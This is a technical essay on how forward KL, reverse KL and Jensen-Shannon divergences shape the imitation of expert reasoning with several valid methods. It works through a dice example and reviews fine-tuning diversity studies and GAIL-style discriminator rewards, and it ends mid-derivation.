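# Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives for imitating expert reasoning that has several valid solutions

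## Several valid solutions and three ways to measure a mismatch

Imitation learning trains a model on recorded examples of an expert's behaviour, without an explicit reward that defines good behaviour. It has long been used in robotics and now also helps train language models to reason. For reasoning, the examples are worked solutions written by people or by a stronger model, and the learner tries to write similar ones. Training needs a measure of how far the learner is from the expert, and most methods use one from a family of formulas called divergences. The choice of divergence rarely attracts much attention when the expert has only one way of doing the job, but it becomes important when there are several.

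Students can find the probability of rolling at least one six with two fair dice in more than one way. One expert subtracts the probability of no six from one: 1 − (5/6 × 5/6) = 11/36. Another adds the probabilities for the two dice and subtracts that of a double six, which the sum counts twice: 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36 = 11/36. A model that has read many solutions of both kinds may combine them, starting with "one minus" from the first method and continuing with the sum from the second. It then gets the wrong answer: 1 − (1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36) = 25/36. Each half of this solution looks like an expert's work, but experts almost never write the two together.

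### Methods, wordings and mixtures

A trace is a written chain of reasoning together with its final answer. A solution mode is a group of traces that share the essential method. Two traces that both solve the dice problem by subtraction from one belong to the same mode, even if they differ in every sentence. For problems with several valid answers rather than several methods, such as naming a prime number above 100, a mode is the group of traces that reach the same answer. In statistics, "mode" has an older meaning, a peak in a probability curve. A solution mode may not correspond to such a peak, because a method that experts use half the time may have thousands of phrasings, each unlikely.

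How finely to divide solutions into methods is a judgement, and one reader may count two algebraic substitutions as a single method where another counts two. But method has to be kept distinct from wording, because varied wording is easy to mistake for varied methods. A model that explains the subtraction method in a thousand ways but never uses the addition method has lost a mode, while a model that uses one stock paragraph for each method, in the expert's proportions, has lost only variety of wording.

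When there are several modes, imitation can fail in two ways. Mode collapse means the model concentrates on one or a few modes although others are valid. Mode averaging means it produces behaviour between modes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard physical example of a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that always passes on the left shows mode collapse but is safe. A learner whose steering follows a single bell curve of fixed width settles on the average of left and right and drives into the obstacle. The faulty hybrid in the dice problem, which gives 25/36, corresponds to this crash.

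### Three divergences, and who supplies the samples

Write p for the expert distribution, the probabilities with which the expert produces each trace y for a given problem, and π for the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the same traces. Imitation then becomes a matter of bringing π close to p. The three usual measures of closeness all belong to one family, the f-divergences. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, define the family in a form that, for traces, reads

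D_f(p‖π) = Σ π(y) f( p(y)/π(y) ),

where the sum runs over all traces and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The formula looks at the ratio of expert probability to policy probability for each trace, and the choice of f decides how much each kind of wrong ratio costs.

With f(u) = u log u it gives the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/π(y) ).

With f(u) = −log u it gives reverse KL:

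KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each distribution with their equal mixture m = (p + π)/2 and takes the mean of the two results:

JS(p, π) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(π‖m).

JS is symmetric, and with natural logarithms it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. By contrast, forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the expert does, and reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever does something to which the expert gives zero probability.

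The formulas also differ in whose traces they average over. Forward KL averages over expert traces, and the only part of it that depends on the policy is the average log-probability the policy gives to those traces. A set of expert solutions is therefore enough to train on, and behaviour cloning trains this way. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own traces and requires the probability that the expert would have written each one. That probability is usually unknown, because the expert is available only as a finite set of samples. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) points out that a distribution made only of those samples gives zero probability to everything else, so reverse KL against it is useless as a practical objective. JS needs traces from both the expert and the policy. A discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the two kinds of trace apart, can estimate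 the ratio JS needs, and the imitation method GAIL works this way. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) sorts much of the field by the divergence each method minimizes.

Developers have more freedom in distillation, where the expert is itself a language model (the teacher) and the policy is usually a smaller one (the student). The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in any text. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, stress that this separates the choice of who writes the text from the choice of divergence, whereas the formulas for whole traces tie the two together. A developer can let the student write the text and still compute forward KL at every token, or let the teacher write and compute reverse KL. "Reverse KL" in a distillation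 paper may therefore refer to the formula, the source of the text, or both.

### Why all three agree on a perfect copy

The three divergences have the same optimum, provided that the policy can reach it. Because f is convex, the average of f over the ratios is at least f of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio, weighted by π, is Σ π(y) · p(y)/π(y) = Σ p(y) = 1, and f(1) = 0, so no f-divergence is negative. For the functions behind forward KL, reverse KL and JS, the divergence is zero only when every ratio equals one, that is, when π = p. A perfect copy of the expert, with all its modes in the same proportions, therefore minimizes reverse KL as well as forward KL.

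The terms "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" therefore describe how divergences behave when the policy fails to match the expert. This commonly happens because the policy lacks the capacity to represent the expert, training stops too early, or there are too few expert samples. With too few samples, the policy may match the data perfectly and still miss the expert. If experts use some method one time in twenty and a developer collects twenty traces of a problem, the chance that the method never appears among them is 0.95 to the twentieth power, about 36 per cent. Forward KL covers only the modes in the data, so it would not train the policy to cover the missing method.

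Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order when the policy is close to the expert. The same holds for other f-divergences, up to a constant factor that depends on f. The divergences can therefore lead to different behaviour only when the policy is far from the expert, either because it starts there or because it cannot get closer.

### Three outcomes worked through

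Suppose that for the dice problem the expert uses method A (subtraction from one) with probability 0.50, method B (addition) with probability 0.49, and the faulty hybrid with probability 0.01. One imperfect policy, the committed policy, almost always uses A, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for A, B and the hybrid. Another, the spread policy, uses both methods but often produces the hybrid, with probabilities (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). The table also includes a worse spread policy and a lopsided one. All values use natural logarithms, and a lower value means a closer match. A divergence "prefers" one policy to another only in the sense that its value for that policy is lower.

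| Policy (A, B, hybrid) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Spread (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Worse spread (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.86 | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| Lopsided (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Forward KL is much lower for the spread policy than for the committed one, and almost all of the difference comes from a single term. The expert uses B 49 times as often as the committed policy does, which contributes 0.49 × ln 49, or 1.91. The spread policy's hybrids have almost no direct effect and matter only because they take probability away from A and B. Reverse KL is lower for the committed policy. The spread policy produces hybrids thirty times as often as the expert, which adds 0.30 × ln 30, or 1.02. The committed policy's rare use of B adds very little, because reverse KL averages over the policy's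 own traces and few of those use B.

JS ranks this pair the same way as forward KL. If the spread policy produces twice as many hybrids, however, the JS ranking reverses, with 0.25 for this worse spread policy and 0.19 for the committed one. Forward KL still favors the spread policy, at 0.86. That is an odd ranking if the aim is to get the sum right, since the committed policy is correct 99 times in 100 and the worse spread policy only 40.

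Suppose a policy produces some hybrids and divides its remaining probability equally between A and B. As the share of hybrids rises from a low level, the committed policy becomes the better match under reverse KL once hybrids pass about 26 per cent of traces, under JS at about 49 per cent, and under forward KL only at about 81 per cent. Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives therefore seem to differ mainly in how heavily they penalise missing methods relative to faulty traces.

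The lopsided policy shows that reverse KL does not always favour commitment. This policy uses both methods in the wrong proportions but makes no extra errors, and its reverse KL is only 0.08, compared with 0.62 for the committed policy. Reverse KL favours commitment when the alternative produces traces that the expert would hardly ever write. The lopsided policy's forward and reverse KL are also nearly equal, as expected from the result on gradients near the optimum.

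*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact value of reverse KL for a model that may choose only one component of a distribution whose components do not overlap. The value is minus the logarithm of the chosen component's weight, so the best choice is the heaviest component. In the dice example, reverse KL is −ln 0.50 = 0.69 if the model commits fully to A and −ln 0.49 = 0.71 if it commits fully to B. The difference is so small that the starting point of training could easily decide which method the model learns. *CoDMD* adds that reverse KL never directly penalises the components left out. This is true in the sense that committing to A gives 0.69 whether the other half of the expert's work is one method or forty. However, a full copy of the expert's distribution has a reverse KL of zero, so it is still better than any single mode.

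The example considers only the policy's three outcomes, but real traces also differ in wording. Ke and colleagues prove that grouping outcomes can never increase an f-divergence, so comparing only methods gives a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions over traces. A policy that matches the expert's methods exactly can still have a large divergence over full traces because it phrases things differently.

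### One Gaussian, two peaks

Most explanations of forward and reverse KL use a picture instead of a table. The expert is a curve with two or more peaks, and the policy is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to it. Forward KL stretches the Gaussian across the peaks and puts much of its weight in the valley between them, while reverse KL places it on one peak. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026), a paper on distilling reasoning, still uses this picture and explicitly describes the student in it as having one peak and limited capacity.

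The difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives can be modest, even in the standard example of fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. Nowozin and colleagues computed the best fits numerically under several divergences. Forward KL gave a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, reverse KL gave 1.58 and 1.63, and JS fell in between at 1.31 and 1.75. The reverse KL fit is shifted and somewhat narrower than the forward KL fit, but it does not collapse to a narrow peak.

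The older papers disagree about JS. Huszár finds that under such a mismatch JS behaves more like reverse KL than forward KL. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) reports that minimising JS gives a Gaussian that fits one mode well and ignores other parts of the data. Ke and colleagues group JS with forward KL, as a divergence that interpolates between modes. In their simplest test, the expert picks actions a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner must choose among three fixed policies: always a, always b, or a mixture M that picks a and b with probability ε₀ each and c the rest of the time. In the case they tabulate, M minimised both forward KL and JS, while a single-action policy minimised reverse KL. When they varied ε₀, JS lay between the other two.

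In that test, JS rates the mixture and the single action equally at exactly ε₀ = 0.25, where M picks the bad action half the time. With fewer bad actions it rates the mixture better, and with more it rates the single action better. Whether JS "covers" or "seeks" therefore depends on how often covering leads to bad actions in the case at hand, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that it may fall into either class. A label for JS that ignores the case seems to me of little use.

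 That label is worth little without the details of the case.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that almost none of this mode-seeking and mode-covering picture carries over to language models. The picture assumes a continuous student distribution with one peak, whereas a language model gives a separate probability to every token in a vocabulary and can have any number of peaks. In their toy experiments, both KL directions reached the teacher's distribution after 200 epochs (passes over the data), whatever its shape. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the same point with two simulations in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A Gaussian shows the familiar mode-seeking and mode-covering behavior, but a flexible table of probabilities matches all the peaks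 under either KL direction.

According to Wu and colleagues, the remaining difference is the order of learning. Forward KL first fits the tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL first fits the unlikely ones. Their gradient formulas show why. For an outcome j, the slope of forward KL with respect to the policy's raw score is π_j − p_j. For reverse KL it is π_j × [ln(π_j/p_j) − KL(π‖p)]. In the dice example, the slope that pushes the committed policy back towards method B is 0.48 under forward KL and about 0.05 under reverse KL. If B has fallen to one trace in ten thousand, with A taking up the difference, the push is more than 500 times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. Reverse KL pushes harder against the spread policy's hybrids, with a downward slope of 0.79 compared with 0.29 under forward KL. These are not ratios of training time, because optimisers that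 rescale gradients will change them. But a reverse KL run that stops early may well leave a method neglected even though the optimum includes it.

However, Wu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that mode-seeking and mode-covering do not occur in language models. Their proof assumes that the scores at each token can take any value. In a real network, the same weights produce the scores for every context, so improving one context may make another worse. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the equivalence requires enough capacity and exact optimisation, which distillation rarely has.

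Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model to isolate this effect. Each context has a fixed random vector, which one shared weight matrix turns into next-token probabilities, so adding contexts makes it impossible for the student to copy the teacher perfectly. With few contexts, the student ends with almost the same entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) as the teacher under either KL. With more contexts, forward KL leaves the student more spread out than the teacher, and reverse KL leaves it less spread out. With even more contexts, or a very diffuse teacher, reverse KL also leaves the student more spread out, which we would not expect from the Gaussian picture. The experiment shows that the direction of KL can matter for a softmax model at convergence, but it does not count solution modes, because entropy over tokens does not separate different methods from different wordings.

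The valley between the two peaks is the part of the Gaussian picture that transfers least well to text. A single bell curve that covers two peaks on a number line must also cover the values between them, but an autoregressive model can cover two solution methods without writing hybrids. It writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, and the probability of a trace is the product of the token probabilities. It can therefore open with "one minus" half the time and with "add" the other half, and then finish each solution correctly.

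Hybrids appear when later steps don't depend on the earlier choice of method. For example, an expert might use A half the time and B half the time, never mixing them, in traces with two steps, an opening and a completion, while the policy's completion cannot depend on its opening. Huszár writes forward KL for such a pair as the divergence of the first step plus the average divergence of the second step given the first. The restricted policy that minimizes it matches the frequencies of each step, half A and half B, and therefore writes a hybrid half the time. Reverse KL is infinite for any policy that writes hybrids, so the policy that minimizes it commits to one method. JS gives both policies the same value, 0.22. This is a discrete version of the Gaussian example, except that the policy is limited in memory rather than shape. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can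 condition on its opening words, so it doesn't have to fail this way. How often it does is an empirical question, and probably depends on how far the choice of method is from the step that relies on it.

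## Copying expert traces directly

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to give high probability to the expert's recorded traces. For language models it is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is often the first stage in teaching a model to reason. The method follows directly from forward KL, whose definition splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y).

The first sum is the negative entropy of the expert distribution. It is constant because training changes π but not p, so minimising forward KL means maximising Σ p(y) log π(y), the average log-probability of expert traces under the policy.

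The training loss is the negative of the average log-probability the model assigns to expert traces, so it equals forward KL plus the expert's entropy. If experts split evenly between two methods and nothing in the problem predicts which they will use, the choice of method alone adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the average loss per trace, even for a perfect copy. A model with a lower loss from this choice on its training data can predict the method there, possibly because it has memorised the examples.

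Since the probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, its log-probability is a sum:

log π(y) = Σ log π(y_t | problem, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) show in *InverseRLignment* that forward KL over whole traces and the usual next-token loss are the same objective. The loss has no separate term for solution methods, so it affects the model's choice of method only through individual tokens.

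### Where two methods diverge

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that at a single token position, one training example raises the recorded token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. In their example, the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the recorded token. Its score rises by 0.8 units, while the others fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

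The loss therefore lowers the probability of another valid method's opening just as it does for nonsense, and lowers it more if the model already gives that opening a high probability. In the dice problem, every subtraction trace makes the addition method less likely, and vice versa. These effects cancel on average when the model uses the two openings as often as they appear in the data. Coverage under forward KL depends on this balance between examples.

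A model that covers both methods also risks mixing them at every later step where it could switch from one to the other. Suppose a policy chooses correctly between two equally common methods, but at each of ten later steps gives 5 per cent of its probability to a continuation from the wrong method. About 40 per cent of its solutions are then hybrids, yet its forward KL is only 0.51. A policy that never mixes methods but uses one of them only once in a hundred times has a forward KL of 1.61. As in the earlier three-outcome example, hybrids raise the forward KL only by taking probability from expert traces, so a fatal error raises it no more than a harmless phrase that experts never use, if the policy gives both the same probability.

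A low forward KL limits both problems. If its value is δ, traces that the expert never writes can make up at most 1 − e^(−δ) of the policy's output. At δ = 0.1, that is just under 10 per cent, and a method that experts use half the time must still make up at least 29 per cent of the output. The limit is much weaker for rare methods. If experts use a method in one trace in twenty, the policy could use it in only about one in 370.

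These limits apply to the forward KL of the whole trace, which adds up over its tokens. An average of 0.001 per token comes to 1.0 over 1,000 tokens, which would allow up to 63 per cent of the model's traces to be ones the expert never writes. Developers usually can't calculate this KL from the training loss, because they rarely know the expert's entropy.

### Errors in the model's own text

During training, the model predicts each next token after text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe the same mismatch for robots. Behaviour cloning averages its loss over the situations the expert visited, while the trained policy may reach others. If a model writes "one minus" and then switches to the sum of probabilities, it has no expert example of how to continue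 from there. Its next step may be worse, and errors can build up.

Forward KL does not constrain what a policy does after it departs from the expert's traces. If the expert never writes the faulty opening, a policy that notices the mistake and corrects it has the same forward KL as one that continues to a wrong answer. Reducing the loss can make the first mistake rarer, but any ability to recover has to come from pretraining or generalisation.

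In DAgger, an established remedy in robotics, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches, so an expert must be available during training. Sun and van der Schaar note that language models have an advantage here, because each action only adds a token to the text and developers can generate the model's own traces whenever they need them. Developers still lack a reward for judging those traces. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that, in simulated control tasks, adversarial imitation outperformed behaviour cloning mostly because it matched the situations the expert visits. This suggests that some failures blamed on forward KL's mode-covering come instead from training only on the expert's own situations.

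Expert traces can also include mistakes and their corrections. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier projects, Stream of Search and Searchformer, that train on written-out searches with failed branches and recoveries. These traces teach the model how to recover from the kinds of mistakes they contain.

### One trace per problem

Reasoning datasets typically give one solution for each problem, so the loss on that problem is lowest when the model gives the recorded trace a probability of one. The model can only learn to cover several methods on a new problem by generalising across training problems. If half of the similar training problems use subtraction and half use addition, and the model can't tell which method a problem will use, it should learn to use each half the time. But a large model can often find some incidental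 feature that separates the two groups.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They built two datasets, each with equal numbers of prose and Python solutions. In one, each problem had only one kind of solution, and in the other, each problem had both. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With one kind per problem, pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. With both kinds, pass@k at large k fell only slightly.

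On test problems, the model trained on one kind of solution per problem answered some questions almost always in code and others almost always in prose, while the other model used a more even mixture on each question. A dataset can therefore be perfectly balanced overall and still teach a model to favor one kind of solution on each problem. Code and prose are perhaps unusually easy to tell apart, and both can express the same mathematical method, so the experiment is a better test of the mechanism than a measure of how many methods a model loses.

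A second experiment used chains of variable definitions that split into two branches, only one of which led to the variable being asked about. The training solutions took the correct branch without explaining why. A model that can't look ahead should give each branch a probability of one half, but the trained models became highly confident even when they were wrong. Reordering the definitions could change which branch they chose, which suggests that they had learned accidental cues. When Nguyen and colleagues added a line naming the variables on the path and the branch to take, coverage no longer fell, and one small model reached 93 per cent at pass@1 and 100 per cent at pass@8. Because only one branch is valid, the experiment is evidence that the models became unjustifiably confident, but not direct evidence that they lost valid methods.

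The model may retain alternative solutions even when it rarely uses them. Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the lost coverage by starting each answer with one of the eight most likely first tokens. For most of training, this worked better than raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, but by the eighth epoch its advantage over a moderately raised temperature was at most about two percentage points.

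### How fine-tuning narrows a model over time

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, report one of the clearest cases of narrowing. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. When the model learned to give answers without reasoning, four epochs raised pass@1 from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 65.2 to 44.5 per cent. Training on worked solutions gave a much milder result:

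| Training data | Epoch | pass@1 | Large-k result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 4.4% | 65.2% (pass@256) |
| Answers only | 4 | 7.4% | 44.5% (pass@256) |
| Worked solutions | 1 | 4.3% | 51.2% (pass@64) |
| Worked solutions | 3 | 9.0% | 61.7% (pass@64) |
| Worked solutions | 5 | 9.9% | 60.9% (pass@64) |

With worked solutions, the fall after the third epoch is about the size of the measurement error.

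Pass@k is only indirect evidence about methods. A model that solves the dice problem by subtraction every time has a perfect pass@k even though it has lost the addition method. For a single problem, pass@k always rises with pass@1, so across a set of problems the two can move in opposite directions only if a model improves on some and gets worse on others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. A model that is always right on one and always wrong on the other scores 50 per cent at any k, while a model with a 10 per cent chance on each scores higher once it has seven samples.

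Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, came closer to measuring methods. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and counted the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. As fine-tuning continued, this number fell, the final answers and full text became less varied, and the samples for each problem converged towards a single trace. The effect was weaker when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a broad set of traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and pass@k on a mathematics contest never fell, although it rose more slowly. The steepest losses therefore seem to come from repeated training on narrow data or bare answers, rather than from fine-tuning in general.

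Fine-tuning narrows a model's answers partly by removing bad ones. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tests whether good answers are lost too, using board games in which a position can have several optimal moves. Fine-tuned models lost more variety in their moves than their level of accuracy required, especially when they reasoned before moving. Training on several optimal moves per position restored some of that variety. The games were small, but this is good evidence that fine-tuning can discard alternatives that are just as good as the one it keeps.

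The loss of variety also appears in open-ended writing, where it is harder to judge. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a diversity score for creative writing fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.202 by the end of post-training. Most of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, but the score doesn't measure how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

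### Several traces per problem

Adding traces for each problem helps only if they differ in method. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined 1,600 problems with at least ten solutions each. A language model judged that all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy for 58 per cent of the problems. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that 16 samples per question from a strong teacher were less varied than a dataset built from several problem-solving approaches. The teacher's samples had a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items, of 10.95, compared with 13.81 for the other dataset.

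Ju and colleagues had a language model summarise each solution in a few steps so that they could select solutions that differed. They matched each step of the shorter summary to the most similar step of the longer one and averaged the distances. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 examples, either 300 problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three. With three solutions per problem, selected to differ, pass@1 was similar and pass@16 was an average of 2.80 percentage points higher over three benchmarks. The largest gain, 4.99 points, was about one and a half problems on a contest with only 30.

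Their controls on the hardest MATH problems help to explain the gain:

| Training set (300 examples) | pass@16 |
|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 77.43% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 77.24% |
| 100 random problems, three selected solutions each | 77.43% |
| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 78.36% |
| 100 selected problems, three selected solutions each | 79.29% |

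Training on three random solutions per problem gave no benefit, and neither did selecting solutions for randomly chosen problems, presumably because many of those problems had only one strategy. The gain depended on finding problems that experts solve in different ways. Even then, the model trained on three methods per problem produced slightly less varied solutions than the baseline on problems it found easy, meaning those it solved in at least 13 of 16 attempts.

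In a smaller experiment, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found about the same performance whether 50 examples covered 50 problems with one solution each, 25 with two, or 10 with five. This doesn't contradict Ju and colleagues, since the experiment selected solutions for correctness, not for differences in method.

The gains are larger when fine-tuning precedes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) drew two equal-sized training sets from the same pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. After identical reinforcement learning, the model first trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 percentage points higher at pass@8 on puzzle types absent from fine-tuning. Over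 the whole test, it alone solved 1,133 questions, and the other model alone solved 53. When a single model had written all the candidate solutions, training on the varied set still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks.

The comparison probably overstates what a developer would gain in practice, because the similar set came from one dense region of the pool and was narrower than a random sample. The comparison also drew solutions from across the whole pool, so it doesn't distinguish several methods for one problem from different methods for different problems.

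Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the number of problems the model solves on only some attempts, since with their form of reinforcement learning the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, the varied model had such mixed results on 35 of 64 prompts (54.7 per cent) and the similar model on 30 (46.9 per cent). This small difference is rather weak support for the explanation, though the gains themselves are large.

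### Losses that push less hard

Other remedies don't change the training data. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from the same run, which raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Chen and colleagues changed the loss to maximise the chance that the recorded answer appears at least once in N samples. Once that answer's probability passes about 1/N, the loss pushes it up less and less. On worked MATH solutions, an approximate version of this loss with N = 64 raised pass@64 from 60.9 to 64.3 per cent after five epochs, but lowered pass@1 from 9.9 to 7.8 per cent.

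Li and colleagues' alternative, GEM, changes how the loss treats the other tokens. In its simplest form, it pushes down only the model's most likely token, and only until the recorded token becomes the most likely. The general form pushes tokens down in proportion to q ∝ π^(1/β), a sharpened version of the model's probabilities π. At β = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning. At β = 0.5, if the recorded token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has 0.1, the recorded token gets an upward push of about 0.012, compared with 0.1 in ordinary fine-tuning.

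GEM trains the model towards a flattened version of the expert's distribution p. Training settles when π ∝ p^β, so at β = 0.5 a choice that experts split 70 to 30 ends up at about 60 to 40. Li and colleagues prove that the method corresponds to minimising reverse KL with an entropy bonus. This means an objective based on a supposedly mode-seeking divergence can spread probability more evenly than forward KL does. With one trace per problem and β above zero, the loss still favours certainty, but the pressure towards it fades much sooner.

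In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5 points in chat and 8 in code generation when the model could sample repeatedly, and it often matched the baselines with half as many samples. These results suggest that GEM preserves useful variety in general, but they don't show that the model keeps distinct methods for the same mathematical problem.

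## What a discriminator's reward makes the policy minimise

Behaviour cloning scores the model only on text the expert wrote, while adversarial imitation also scores the model's own text. It trains a discriminator to tell expert traces from policy traces and rewards the policy for traces that look like the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, GAIL. Papers tend to associate GAIL with JS divergence, its successor AIRL with reverse KL, and a variant called FAIRL with forward KL. These labels depend on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, and papers that use the same name don't always use the same formula.

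### One round of GAIL

Ho and Ermon designed GAIL for simulated robots, where a state is the robot's situation and an action is a movement. In text, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. GAIL compares how often the expert and the policy produce each state-action pair. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy generates a batch of its own trajectories, which for text are traces.
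2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that makes it better at separating the policy's pairs from the expert's.
3. The discriminator's output on the policy's pairs becomes their reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly so that it earns more of this reward.

The next round starts with fresh samples from the policy. The expert's data stay the same throughout.

Matching state-action pairs is weaker than matching trajectories if the state leaves out the past. In the earlier example of two-step solutions, a policy that chooses each step independently produces every step as often as the expert does, yet half of its solutions are hybrids. A discriminator given one step at a time can't detect the hybrids, but one given the whole text up to each token can, because the last state-action pair then contains the complete trace.

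Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, using a few expert trajectories per dataset, with about 50 state-action pairs from each. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance at every dataset size. Training took about as much simulator interaction as training the experts on the true reward. The training objective also includes an entropy bonus, which favours varied behaviour, but they set its weight to zero on every task except one.

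### The best possible discriminator

Let D(y) be the probability of "expert" that the discriminator gives to trace y, and suppose that it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy traces. Training maximises

Σ p(y) log D(y) + Σ π(y) log(1 − D(y)).

Each trace contributes p log D + π log(1 − D), whose derivative with respect to D is p/D − π/(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + π(y) ).

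When the discriminator is optimal, the odds D/(1 − D) equal p/π and its objective equals 2 JS − 2 ln 2. Every f-divergence depends on the ratio p/π, so the same discriminator can be used for any of them.

In the dice problem, the committed policy uses subtraction 98 per cent of the time, and addition and the faulty hybrid 1 per cent each. The best discriminator assigns 0.34 to its subtraction traces, 0.98 to addition and 0.50 to the hybrid. These scores measure relative frequency, not correctness, so the faulty hybrid scores higher than a correct subtraction because the policy produces hybrids exactly as often as the expert does but subtractions almost twice as often. For the spread policy, which produces hybrids 30 per cent of the time, the scores are 0.59 for subtraction, 0.58 for addition and 0.03 for the hybrid.

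Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half for every trace, so all traces get the same reward and changing the policy would not increase its expected reward. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes that methods that use a discriminator's reward do not recover a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour.

### Three rewards, three objectives

Reinforcement learning holds the reward r fixed and raises its average, Σ π(y) r(y), whose gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). The gradient of a divergence has the same form, with the derivative of the divergence with respect to π(y) in place of r(y). Reinforcement learning therefore performs gradient descent on a divergence if the reward equals minus that derivative. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one.

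With D at its optimum, the two derivatives needed are

∂(2 JS)/∂π(y) = log( 2π/(p + π) ) = log(1 − D) + ln 2,

∂KL(π‖p)/∂π(y) = log(π/p) + 1 = −[log D − log(1 − D)] + 1.

The first line shows that GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), gives the gradient of JS. The second shows that AIRL's reward, the discriminator's logit log D − log(1 − D), gives the gradient of reverse KL. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves −log D plus a constant, so the reward log D gives the gradient of KL(π‖p) − 2 JS.

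Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, reach the same three results for image generators. There the gradient passes through the discriminator into the generated image, which discrete tokens don't allow, but the expected gradient is the same. Their proof has the wrong sign on one term, the KL between the new and the old generator, but the error doesn't affect the result because that term's gradient is zero where they evaluate it.

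The reward log D comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of training. Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly everything the policy writes, and −log(1 − D) barely differs between traces. Suppose the expert writes one bad trace a thousandth as often as the policy does, and another a ten-thousandth as often. The first gets a reward only 0.0009 higher than the second under −log(1 − D), but 2.3 higher under log D.

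This looks like a technical convenience, but it changes the objective. Arjovsky and Bottou thought the result looked like a fault, because the minus sign in front of JS seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, show that it does not. With m as the equal mixture of p and π,

KL(π‖p) − 2 JS = 2 KL(m‖p),

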